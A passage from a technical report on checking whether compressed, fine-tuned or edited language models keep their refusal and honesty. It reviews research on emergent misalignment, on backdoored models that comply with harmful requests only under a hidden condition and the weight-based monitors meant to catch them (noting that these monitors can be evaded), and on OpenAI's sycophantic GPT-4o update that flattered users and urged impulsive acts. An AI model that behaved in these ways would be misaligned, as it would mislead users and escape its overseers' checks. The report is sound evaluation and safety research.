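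For the two models that shifted, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit weights to get the rounding error, then made altered versions of it. Three versions shuffled the error within small groups of weights, three replaced it with Gaussian noise of the same size, and one reversed its sign. In Qwen, the six random versions changed compliance by an average of 0.4 points, and the real error raised it by 5.8 points more than that (interval 3.0 to 8.7). In Llama, the random versions changed compliance by an average of −1.1 points, and the real error lowered it by a further 9.1 points (5.9 to 12.3). Reversing the error gave estimates of the opposite sign in both models, though neither was significant by itself.

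The next table compares some of the Llama builds. Likelihood loss is the average fall in log-probability per token on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts.

| Llama-3.2-3B build | Likelihood loss (nats) | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| AWQ, another 4-bit method | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Default 4-bit | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error reversed | 0.061 | +3.7 |
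| Shuffled error, first draw | 0.067 | −7.3 |
| Gaussian noise, first draw | 0.067 | +6.5 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Twice the rounding error | 0.224 | −17.8 |

This is nearly the same measure as the teacher-forced divergence that Young used, and it doesn't rank the builds by their effect on refusal. Two builds with a loss of 0.067 nats moved compliance in opposite directions. It doesn't rank the models by their effect either, since Llama lost the least likelihood of the three at 4 bits but had the largest free-start shift. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 lost nearly twice as much likelihood as the default format (0.265 nats against 0.144) without a significant forced-start shift. A greater loss went with a greater shift only when the pattern of the error stayed fixed and its size grew.

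If the real error were just one more random draw, it would still produce a larger shift in the observed direction than any of the random builds one time in seven. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only on the two of six model-and-setting combinations that had already shown a shift, which makes the real error more likely to stand out. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this problem, because the weights are the same. Reversing and scaling the error gives stronger evidence that each shift depends on a specific pattern of error. These results don't show that rounding is generally more harmful than noise, and rounding made Llama more cautious.

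Safety results for one 4-bit build therefore don't carry over to another. llama.cpp's common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model in these tests. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which no build in this format changed refusal by more than 3 points, while other methods and lower precisions changed it by up to 57.

### Refusal directions after pruning and quantisation

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared the refusal direction before and after compression in two Llama chat models. They tested two kinds of quantisation and two kinds of pruning, which sets less important weights to zero. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression was at least 0.99 for quantisation,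 but between 0.34 and 0.90 for pruning.

They conclude that this explains why quantised models keep more of their safety than pruned ones, a difference Hong and colleagues had reported earlier. But their own attack results cover only pruned models and fit the explanation poorly. The table shows how often attacks with added adversarial text succeeded on two pruned versions of Llama 3 8B. The pruning method was the same for both, but the sample data used to decide which weights mattered was different.

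| Llama 3 8B version | Similarity to the original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1% |
| Pruned using refused harmful requests | 0.73 | 4% |
| Pruned using general instructions | 0.90 | 13% |

The version with the more similar direction lost more safety. The sample data may explain this, since pruning guided by refused requests is more likely to keep the weights needed for refusal. Some of the low similarities may also come from the procedure, which selects the best layer and token position for each model separately. The selected layer and position matched the original model's only in the pruned model with a similarity of 0.90. For the other pruned models, the comparison mixes a change in the direction with a change in where the researchers measured it.

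The refusal direction can also survive while behaviour changes, as Kaya found by measuring how far each build moved the activations along it. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved them towards compliance, as expected, but several other builds moved them nearly as far without making the model more compliant. The same 4-bit build moved them even further in the free start, where the model's behaviour didn't change. A similarity above 0.99 therefore suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact, but it can't replace a count of refusals.

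### Thresholds for "lossless" compression

The case for KL divergence is strongest where developers have long relied on benchmark accuracy. Dutta and colleagues found that most quantised models kept their accuracy within one percentage point of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips nearly cancel because wrong answers are more likely to change than right ones. For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and quantisation changes 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, three right answers become wrong and about five wrong answers change. If two of those wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by only one point although five answers have flipped. Flips in opposite directions don't cancel in KL divergence, which is why it followed the number of flips so closely. Models with more flips also did worse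 in written conversations.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for KL divergence. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieving facts from long texts. All six models kept their original accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats.

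They also define a stricter standard for compression, which requires the two models' next-token probabilities to overlap by at least 99% on average, where overlap is one minus the total variation distance. A version of Qwen3-8B that met this standard had a KL divergence of 0.0023. When it read the original's responses to 15 varied prompts, it ranked a different token first at 1.9% of positions, and none of the changes altered a fact. It also used no more reasoning text than the original to solve maths problems, whereas an ordinary 4-bit version used 2.9% more.

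This is good evidence that a model keeps its abilities when the divergence is low enough. Above the threshold, the relation between divergence and ability depends on the model. One 4-bit method gave Llama 3.1 8B a divergence of 0.017 and preserved 97.9% of its benchmark performance. The same method gave Llama 3.3 70B a higher divergence, 0.024, but preserved 99.9%.

Helcig and colleagues did not test the threshold on refusal or honesty. Their benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code, retrieval and instruction following, and the 15 prompts are requests for things like a cookie recipe or an explanation of photosynthesis. They also compute KL divergence over only the original model's ten most likely tokens. If a compliant opening is not among those ten, an increase in its probability affects the measured divergence only to the extent that it lowers the probabilities of those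 ten.

The half-size rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to such a test for refusal. It reduced compliance by 5.8 points and raised the loss on harmless replies by 0.005 nats per token. That increase is well below the threshold, but it isn't a proper estimate of KL divergence because the replies were decoded greedily instead of sampled. Averaging the increases for the full-size error and its reverse (0.038 and 0.061) cancels the part that depends on the error's sign and gives a rough estimate of 0.05 nats. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so it would be about 0.012 nats at half size.

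On this estimate, refusal moved by several points just above the divergence at which benchmark accuracy begins to fall. The shift here was towards caution, but Qwen's shift at full size was away from it, and the divergence doesn't predict the direction. No one yet knows whether refusal and honesty hold steady at 0.002 nats, where the strictest compressed models lie. Researchers could test this by repeating the noise experiment with harmful requests and a test of honesty in place of the benchmarks.

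## Fine-tuning and factual edits that change behaviour outside the tested prompts

A developer can also build the divergence check into fine-tuning by penalising KL divergence from the original model. A hard test of this approach is emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on many topics that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow one. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it, trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views in reply to questions unrelated to code.

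### A KL penalty and its rivals

To compare safeguards, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets about code, law, medicine and security. Each contained 6,000 harmful answers whose harm was not obvious. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions on general subjects, and counted an answer as misaligned if an automatic judge found it coherent but scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

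With the KL safeguard, training minimised

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The researchers computed the divergence on those same training examples, so the penalty covered none of the general questions.

The researchers also tested several other safeguards. One penalises the distance between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Persona-vector steering adds a vector associated with malicious behaviour to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards that behaviour. Inoculation prompting has the same aim but uses a system prompt that tells the model to be malicious. Interleaving mixes 5% ordinary examples on other subjects into the training data. Different versions of interleaving used randomly chosen examples, examples that misaligned models predicted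 much worse than an aligned model did, or the original model's own replies.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions after training on each dataset. The last column shows how much of the narrow harmful behaviour remained compared with training without a safeguard, averaged over the four datasets.

| Safeguard | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Narrow behaviour kept |
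|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | n/a |
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 100% |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 49% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 101% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 53% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 93% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 99% |
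| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 102% |
| Interleaving, original model's replies | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.92 | 0.63 | 102% |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the misaligned answers on every dataset. It also kept the share of general answers that were incoherent to at most 2.3%, compared with 11% to 23% without a safeguard. But it halved the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. That behaviour was harmful in this experiment, but the penalty could also weaken a customer's training for an unusual, legitimate task.

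Tests on harmless tasks suggest that the KL penalty can seriously obstruct learning. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% to 1%, the same as without training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings, or when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, where it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, whereas persona-vector steering cancelled all the benefit of training.

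Except for the reinforcement learning results, these figures come from single runs, so small differences between safeguards mean little. The results also depend heavily on the strength of each safeguard, which the researchers chose in preliminary tests.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

The version of interleaving that uses the original model's replies shows what happens when the constraint covers other prompts. If P is the original model's distribution over whole replies to a prompt and Q is the edited model's, the average training loss on replies sampled from P is

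$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\ln Q(y)\big]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The edit can't change H(P), the entropy of the original model's replies, so training on these replies reduces KL divergence on the prompts they answer. This safeguard is in effect a KL penalty on harmless prompts unrelated to the narrow task.

The penalty on prompts outside the training examples removed between 75% and 98% of the misaligned answers and left the narrow behaviour intact. The penalty on the training examples removed a similar share but also suppressed half of the narrow behaviour, because it limited how much the model could change on the examples meant to change it. The comparison isn't exact, since the two constraints differed in strength and a single reply gives only a rough estimate of the divergence on a prompt. It still supports the view that the choice of prompts determines what a penalty protects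 and what it prevents.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) applied a KL penalty to data unrelated to the narrow task. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group found that the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the harmful behaviour spread again after very little training without it. Their explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution, so training tends towards it unless something prevents this.

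In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They did not find a convincing one, which is consistent with this explanation.

How long these effects last is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. The researchers then found that much of this effect came from a difference in response length. After they equalised the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Whether a safeguard appears fragile or durable may therefore depend on superficial features of the training data.

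A penalty also weakens any later check on the same kind of prompts, because the developer has trained the model to score well on the measure. A low divergence on those prompts is no longer independent evidence that the model changed little overall. The fifth premise from the start of the report applies most strongly here, since training optimises the measure directly instead of only choosing among finished candidates.

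### Why a narrow change can spread

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain unintended changes geometrically. For any input, the gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. Fine-tuning on an example moves the weights along that example's gradient. If another input's gradient points partly in the same direction, the output for that input changes too, even if the two inputs are unrelated.

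The proof makes several assumptions. Training uses gradient descent on squared error, with far fewer examples than weights, and continues until the model fits the examples. The weights move so little that outputs respond almost linearly. There are also technical conditions on smoothness and on how distinct the examples' gradients are. Under these assumptions,

$$\text{spillover}\;\ge\;c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{2}$$

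Spillover is half the mean squared change in output on the inputs that the developer wants to leave alone. The quantity ‖*r*<sub>0</sub>‖ is the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct, σ<sub>max</sub> is the strongest response of the fine-tuning outputs to a unit change in the weights, and *c* is a constant. The overlap γ measures how strongly the outputs on those other inputs respond to weight changes in the directions that fine-tuning can use. It is set by the direction with the weakest response, so the bound tends to become less informative as the number of fine-tuning examples grows.

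A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let its output be θ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and suppose a developer wants to raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent adds 1 to θ<sub>1</sub> and doesn't change θ<sub>2</sub>. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6. For (10, 0), which is much further from the edited input, it rises by 10.

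Now suppose the developer requires the output for (0.6, 0.8) to stay the same. The only solution is to add 1 to θ<sub>1</sub> and subtract 0.75 from θ<sub>2</sub>. A check on (0.6, 0.8) would find no difference, but the output for (0, 1), which the simpler edit didn't change, has fallen by 0.75. A large model has many more weights, so the compensating change may have effects that no user would notice, but a penalty on selected prompts doesn't guarantee this.

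Protecting the chosen input also required moving the weights further, by a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. This matches Soligo and colleagues' finding that a narrow change needs a larger update than a general one. A developer who limits only how far the weights move may therefore favour the edit with more side effects.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models and small neural networks, using artificial data. Spillover rose with the overlap between the edited and unedited inputs. Penalising weight changes made them much smaller, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. Inputs further from the edited ones sometimes changed more. The researchers drew these more distant inputs from a wider distribution, which helps explain the result, because a linear model responds more strongly to larger inputs.

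They did not test real language models, and language models don't train on squared error. The bound also concerns only the size of a change in output, so it can't be used to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The closest evidence from language models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activation shifts on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the evaluation prompts. We would expect this if a narrow edit acts through shared directions, although the theory concerns gradients rather than activations.

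### What specificity tests measure

Developers of factual edits have long tested whether an edit leaves a model's other knowledge intact, a property they call specificity or locality. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey works from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A specificity test then checks an answer that should stay the same, such as the employer of another person at the Illinois Institute.

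*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* describes two common ways to score the result. One compares the edited model's most probable tokens with a reference answer. The other passes the edit if the old employer is still more probable than the new one for the second person.

The paper shows that reference answers can poorly represent a model's knowledge before an edit. It tested an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 2,000 questions from the specificity set of a popular benchmark. The model's answers agreed with the reference answers on only about 33% of the questions. Even on those, the exact reference wording was the model's most probable continuation only 0.5% of the time, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. An unedited model almost always fails a test for the exact wording, so its score can't fall much further if an edit damages it.

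Token-by-token matching, which seems more forgiving, partly measures fluency. The tester feeds the model the earlier tokens of the reference answer, so after "Massachusetts" a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited Llama matched 40.6% of tokens on questions where it agreed with the reference and still matched 37.6% where it disagreed.

Checking only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one is too lenient. Suppose the original model gives the correct employer a probability of 0.90 and the edit's new employer 0.01, and the edit changes these to 0.05 and 0.04. The model now rarely gives the correct answer, but it passes because 0.05 is larger than 0.04. With all other answers grouped together, the KL divergence is about 2.4 nats, so a divergence check would easily detect the change.

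The KL version needs no reference answers and uses first-token KL divergence on each question. It detects changes of any size and avoids the fluency problem, because no part of an answer comes before the prediction. The paper reports that KL-based scores track the strength of an edit's built-in protection for other facts much more closely than the older scores do.

This improves the scoring, but the developer sets the strength of that protection, so the result doesn't show how well the scores predict changes that users would notice. A score at a single token also misses the same changes as any first-token check. Most importantly, the questions are still about facts. They contain no harmful requests and give the model no reason to lie, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the edit affects refusal or honesty. None of the studies described here measured refusal or honesty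 after a factual edit.

### Comparing weights and activations

Some models behave differently only under a particular condition, and testing their outputs can't detect this unless a test creates that condition. A tester can also compare the weights of the original and edited models, which doesn't require knowing the condition.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the edited model's and use singular value decomposition to break the difference into directions ranked by size. The largest directions often correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. While the edited model processes ordinary conversations, a monitor records how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

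If *n* ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one has the highest or lowest value along a given direction is 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

False alarms were rarer in practice. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of models that complied with harmful requests only under a hidden condition, and the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations. In eight of the groups, it caught at least 93% of the responses given under the condition. In the ninth it caught only 67%, which the researchers attribute to how common the condition is in ordinary conversations. The monitor still caught only 70% in a second version of that model with a different condition, so this explanation may be incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that someone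 who knows the method could evade it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried first-token KL divergence and found no reliable signal. They compared one altered model's predictions on different kinds of prompt. The model usually began its replies to harmful requests with "Sorry", but under the hidden condition it often began them with "Sure", as it did for harmless requests. By this measure, harmful requests that met the condition therefore looked more like harmless requests than the refused ones did. The usual divergence check instead compares two models on the same prompt. It might well show a large divergence on a prompt that met the condition, but the tester would first have to find such a prompt.

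Measuring only the overall size of an internal change was also unreliable. For five of the models, the researchers computed the distance between the original and edited activations on each prompt and flagged unusually large values. This caught 97% of the dangerous cases in one model but only 12% in another. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that did not meet the condition, because ordinary safety training had changed the activations on those requests too, and the distance alone doesn't show what caused a change.

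To interpret a direction, a tester still needs examples that activate it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had another model describe the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, while OLMo 7B had one and Llama 3.1 8B had two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji most often, in 50% of its replies. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions did not reliably indicate how often a model used emoji.

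Changing a direction and observing the result gives better evidence about behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with models trained to forget certain subjects. In one case, removing the relevant directions from the activations restored 25 of the 32.5 percentage points that a model had lost on a biology test. In another, the monitor detected 91% of the model's responses on the forgotten subject, the Harry Potter books, but removing the directions didn't restore correct answers, and the model still named the wrong author. A direction that can be used to detect a changed behaviour may therefore not be enough to control it.

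OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar test on models that had become misaligned after training on bad advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features, to find the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most, then raised the activity of each in turn. Raising one feature, which is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins, reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every model without making the replies incoherent. Raising several others also helped. But suppressing many of the most effective features in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent, so a fall in such a feature's activity would not by itself show that a model had become harmful.

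*An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, so a comparison that works on one set of fine-tuned models may not work on another.

Comparing weights would probably add little to the reviewer's assessment of the edited Qwen model. If the developer made the edit in the weights, directional ablation changed them only along the direction it removed. The comparison would recover that direction and confirm that the developer removed what they said they had. It would not show that the model now gives more false answers, because that depends on how the unchanged parts of the network behave without that direction.

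## Choosing prompts, outcomes and controls

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most checks before the release had looked good. The model did well on the company's own test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released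 it because of the user trial. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that a model can pass many tests when none of them measures the disposition that changed. It doesn't show whether the update would have passed a divergence check, because OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't mention such a check. OpenAI had also tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that they caused the problem in combination, so a tester has to examine the finished model as well as each change.

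Such gaps are common. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evaluations of eight model families. By their count, five covered safety, three covered stereotyping, and none covered toxic language or privacy.

Inferring unchanged dispositions from a low divergence depends on five premises. A tester can design a better comparison by measuring whether each premise holds instead of assuming it.

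| What the inference assumes | What the tester can do instead |
|---|---|
| The tested prompts represent the situations that matter | Use prompts that reveal the disposition |
| The average hides no large local change | Report each group of prompts separately, with its highest values |
| A small change in probability means a small change in conduct | Count changed decisions |
| The part measured stands for the whole response | Score complete responses that each model writes itself |
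| The edit was not selected to score well on the check | Keep some prompts that the editor has never seen |

### Prompts that reveal a disposition

For refusal, the tester can write sets of related requests. In one set, the tester might ask how to get into a stranger's email account, how to get into a dead parent's, and how to protect one's own. The first request would test for a loss of refusal and the last for excessive caution. The second is a borderline case, where a small shift is most likely to reverse the model's decision.

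Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used a similar design to study political censorship in language models. The 32 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government ranged from neutral to provocative, and each had a counterpart about another country. A question about the Tiananmen Square killings, for example, was paired with one about the Kent State shootings. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only the more hostile wordings, while several Chinese models refused even neutral questions. A test with only provocative questions would have missed this difference. One Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English but refused some of them in Chinese.

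Truthfulness tests need questions with popular false answers. To test for sycophancy, the tester can ask a factual question neutrally, then ask it again with the user asserting a wrong answer or objecting to the right one. The tester then measures how often the model abandons a correct answer it gave to the neutral version. The prompts should also include cases where the user is right to object, because a model that never changes its mind is faulty too.

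The instructions that accompany a prompt can determine whether a change appears. Kini and colleagues compared chat models with versions trained to reason step by step. In the reasoning versions trained on worked examples, the share of stereotyped responses barely changed under neutral instructions, from 4.9% to 4.5%. When the instructions asked for bias against a particular group, the share fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. When they asked for bias without naming a group, it rose from 1.8% to 6.9%. A tester who used only neutral instructions would have found almost no change, and one who pooled all three conditions would have found an improvement.

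One set of harmful requests isn't enough either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 random examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. The share of harmful responses rose from 11.0% to 26.3% on one set of harmful requests but fell from 7.9% to 5.2% on another. When Young compared two Gemma releases, the newer model seemed to resist refusal removal better with most methods, but this reversed when Young left out a set of malicious-code requests compiled for the study.

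Some of the prompts should stay hidden from whoever makes the edit, because the edit that removes the most refusals on known prompts may not do so on new ones. In Young's study, the method that left the fewest refusals on the 100 development prompts used to choose edits also left the fewest on new prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

### Scoring what the model does

Users read complete answers, so the tester should score the full answers that each model writes. Forced choices between listed answers are a useful addition because they need no judge and can reveal a slight change in preference. But they can understate the effect on users. For the edited Qwen model from the forum post, the rise in false answers when the model wrote its own was more than three times the shift in forced choices.

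Scoring complete answers requires a high length limit. Young stopped each response at 512 tokens, and about two thirds of the responses that the edited models didn't refuse reached that limit. The scoring therefore missed any warning, refusal or dangerous detail that would have come later.

The tester also has to score compliance separately from the absence of refusal phrases. Young compared a list of such phrases with an automatic judge that read each response. The two disagreed on 8% of responses from the original models and 28% of responses from the edited models, which are the ones a tester needs to assess. The list counted some long, compliant answers as refusals because they ended with a disclaimer, and it missed some refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

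A model can also stop refusing without becoming more open. Frank excluded refusals and scored the remaining answers to 16 Chinese-language questions from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points).

| Model | Refused | Average score of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would have rated the last two models as uncensored. The models compared here are separate releases, not edits of one model, and a single automatic judge scored them, so the small differences between their scores mean little. The example still shows why a tester should check what a model says instead of refusing.

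Frank found another case after removing a direction linked to political sensitivity from four models. In Qwen3-8B, refusals disappeared, but only 1% of the answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In the other three models, no answer described the wrong event and 53% were accurate. Counting refusals alone would not have distinguished these outcomes.

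For harmful requests, the tester could use four categories: refusal, evasion, a useless or wrong answer, and usable help. For factual questions, the categories could be a true answer, a false answer, an admission of ignorance, and evasion. The tester should state which responses each percentage covers. Kini and colleagues asked models whether described actions were wrong. After training on worked examples, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7% and refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7%. The two figures after training add up to more than 100%, so either the categories overlap or the accuracy covers only some of the responses. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell how much the models' moral judgement changed and how much they stopped answering.

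### Distance by prompt group

Counting outcomes is the direct way to detect a changed disposition. Divergence is still useful because it can be measured without a judge and can show a tester where to look. For each group of prompts, the tester should report the mean divergence and an upper percentile, such as the 95th. If an edit affects only 1% of the prompts, the 95th percentile can be zero, so the tester should also list the highest individual values and read the responses to those prompts.

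DataShield is evidence that divergence can be informative on the right prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues scored ordinary training examples by how far each would move a model's activations towards compliance. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. For Llama 3 8B and one of the two datasets, the share of harmful responses to a set of harmful requests rose from 5.9% to 39.7% with the highest-scoring examples and fell to 0.3% with the lowest-scoring ones.

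On the same set of requests, the KL divergence from the original model at each token was large for models trained on risky examples, especially in the first few tokens, and stayed small for those trained on safe ones. The paper shows this only in a graph and reports no comparable measurement on harmless prompts. The risky examples may have changed the model more on every kind of prompt, in which case a check on harmless prompts might also have separated the two groups.

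The safe examples changed behaviour too, even though the divergence stayed small. If we treat the shares of harmful responses as probabilities, the data-processing inequality gives a minimum mean divergence over whole responses of

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.059,\,0.397)\approx 0.31\ \text{nats},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(0.059,\,0.003)\approx 0.11\ \text{nats}$$

for the risky and safe examples respectively. Both values are positive, although one model became more dangerous and the other safer. A tester has to look at the responses to find out which way a model moved.

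Kini and colleagues recommend reporting divergence on prompts where trust matters, but their measurements show that splitting prompts into groups doesn't always help. They estimated KL divergence over whole responses for reasoning versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On moral questions, a version trained by reinforcement learning had a divergence of 19.3 nats under ordinary instructions and 22.6 nats under instructions to ignore human values. For a version trained on worked examples, the values were 409.6 and 430.4 nats. Training had changed these models so much that the divergence was also clear on ordinary prompts. Reporting groups separately matters most when divergence on ordinary prompts is low.

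They also observe that the models with the largest divergence tend to lose the most trustworthiness, but there are exceptions. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the version trained with reinforcement learning had a divergence of 346 nats, and one trained on another model's outputs had 357. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 31.4% with reinforcement learning, but only to 20.3% with the other method. The comparison is rough because the toxicity averages cover several models, while each divergence figure comes from a single model. Reasoning models also write long texts before they answer, which raises the total divergence.

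The choice of divergence measure also matters. Young calculated how two measures correlated with the change in average score on five capability benchmarks across 56 edited models. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that higher divergence always went with a worse change in score, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. The correlation was −0.03 for first-token KL divergence (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24) and −0.48 for teacher-forced divergence (−0.66 to −0.24). The two models that lost the most capability had both met the first-token limit.

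This result favours measuring complete responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of response length, because Young computed the two measures on different sets of harmless prompts. The search also kept only edits with a low first-token divergence, and a narrow range of values can hide a relation. Most importantly, the result concerns capability, so it doesn't show that teacher-forced divergence on harmless prompts would predict a change in refusal or honesty.

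A divergence score also depends on which model is used for comparison. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares a model trained to imitate another model with the base model it started from. The average KL divergence between the trained model and its base was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones, so a small divergence was a warning sign. The researchers infer that the unsafe responses came from habits of the base model that survived the training.

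The reference model should be the version whose behaviour the reviewer approved, and it should stay the same over a series of updates. If the developer compares each update only with the previous one, ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by two points could all pass, even though together they lower it by 20 points.

### Three controls

Suppose an edited model complies with 4% of harmful requests and the original with 3%. The tester needs separate controls to check whether repeated runs of the original could differ by that much, whether any similarly sized change to the model would have the same effect, and whether the test would have detected a real loss of refusal.

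When a model samples its responses, running the original model twice on the same prompts shows how much variation to expect without an edit. With greedy decoding, the two runs would usually produce identical text, so the tester can use a nearly neutral edit as the control instead, as Kaya did by storing the weights at 8 bits.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a statistical test that can use such a control. For each prompt, an automatic scorer rates the original model's response *b* and the edited model's response *b*′, for example for toxicity. The test keeps a running total *W*, which starts at 1 and changes after each prompt:

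$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}\times\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores to give different values to the two models, and ε is the amount of change the tester will tolerate. If the models differ by no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The total then does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester reports a change if the total reaches 20.

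Richter and colleagues first compared three chat models with themselves, using different random seeds. The test falsely detected a change in fewer than 5% of trials. They then chose a tolerance by comparing Llama 3 8B with itself under different sampling settings, which gave a distance of 0.0038. A version fine-tuned to refuse less was 20 times as far from the original. A reviewer can judge other distances against these two.

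They also fine-tuned five versions on collections of unrelated tasks. The test detected a change in toxicity in all five at the strict tolerance. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less.

A random edit of equal size is a control that shows whether a change in behaviour comes from the particular edit or from disturbing the model at all. Frank removed sentiment, formality and random directions from five models. These removals changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points, or four prompts out of 48, while removing the political direction eliminated refusals.

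A random edit of "equal size" can match the real edit in how much it changes the weights or how much it changes the outputs. Matching the size of the weight change, as Kaya did, tests whether the pattern of the change matters. Matching the divergence on benign prompts is more useful for judging a divergence check. If random edits with the same divergence leave refusal unchanged but the real edit lowers it, the divergence doesn't determine the effect on refusal. One random edit isn't enough, because Kaya's individual random edits moved compliance in different directions. A loss of refusal under the real edit matters whatever its cause, and a harmless random edit doesn't make that loss acceptable.

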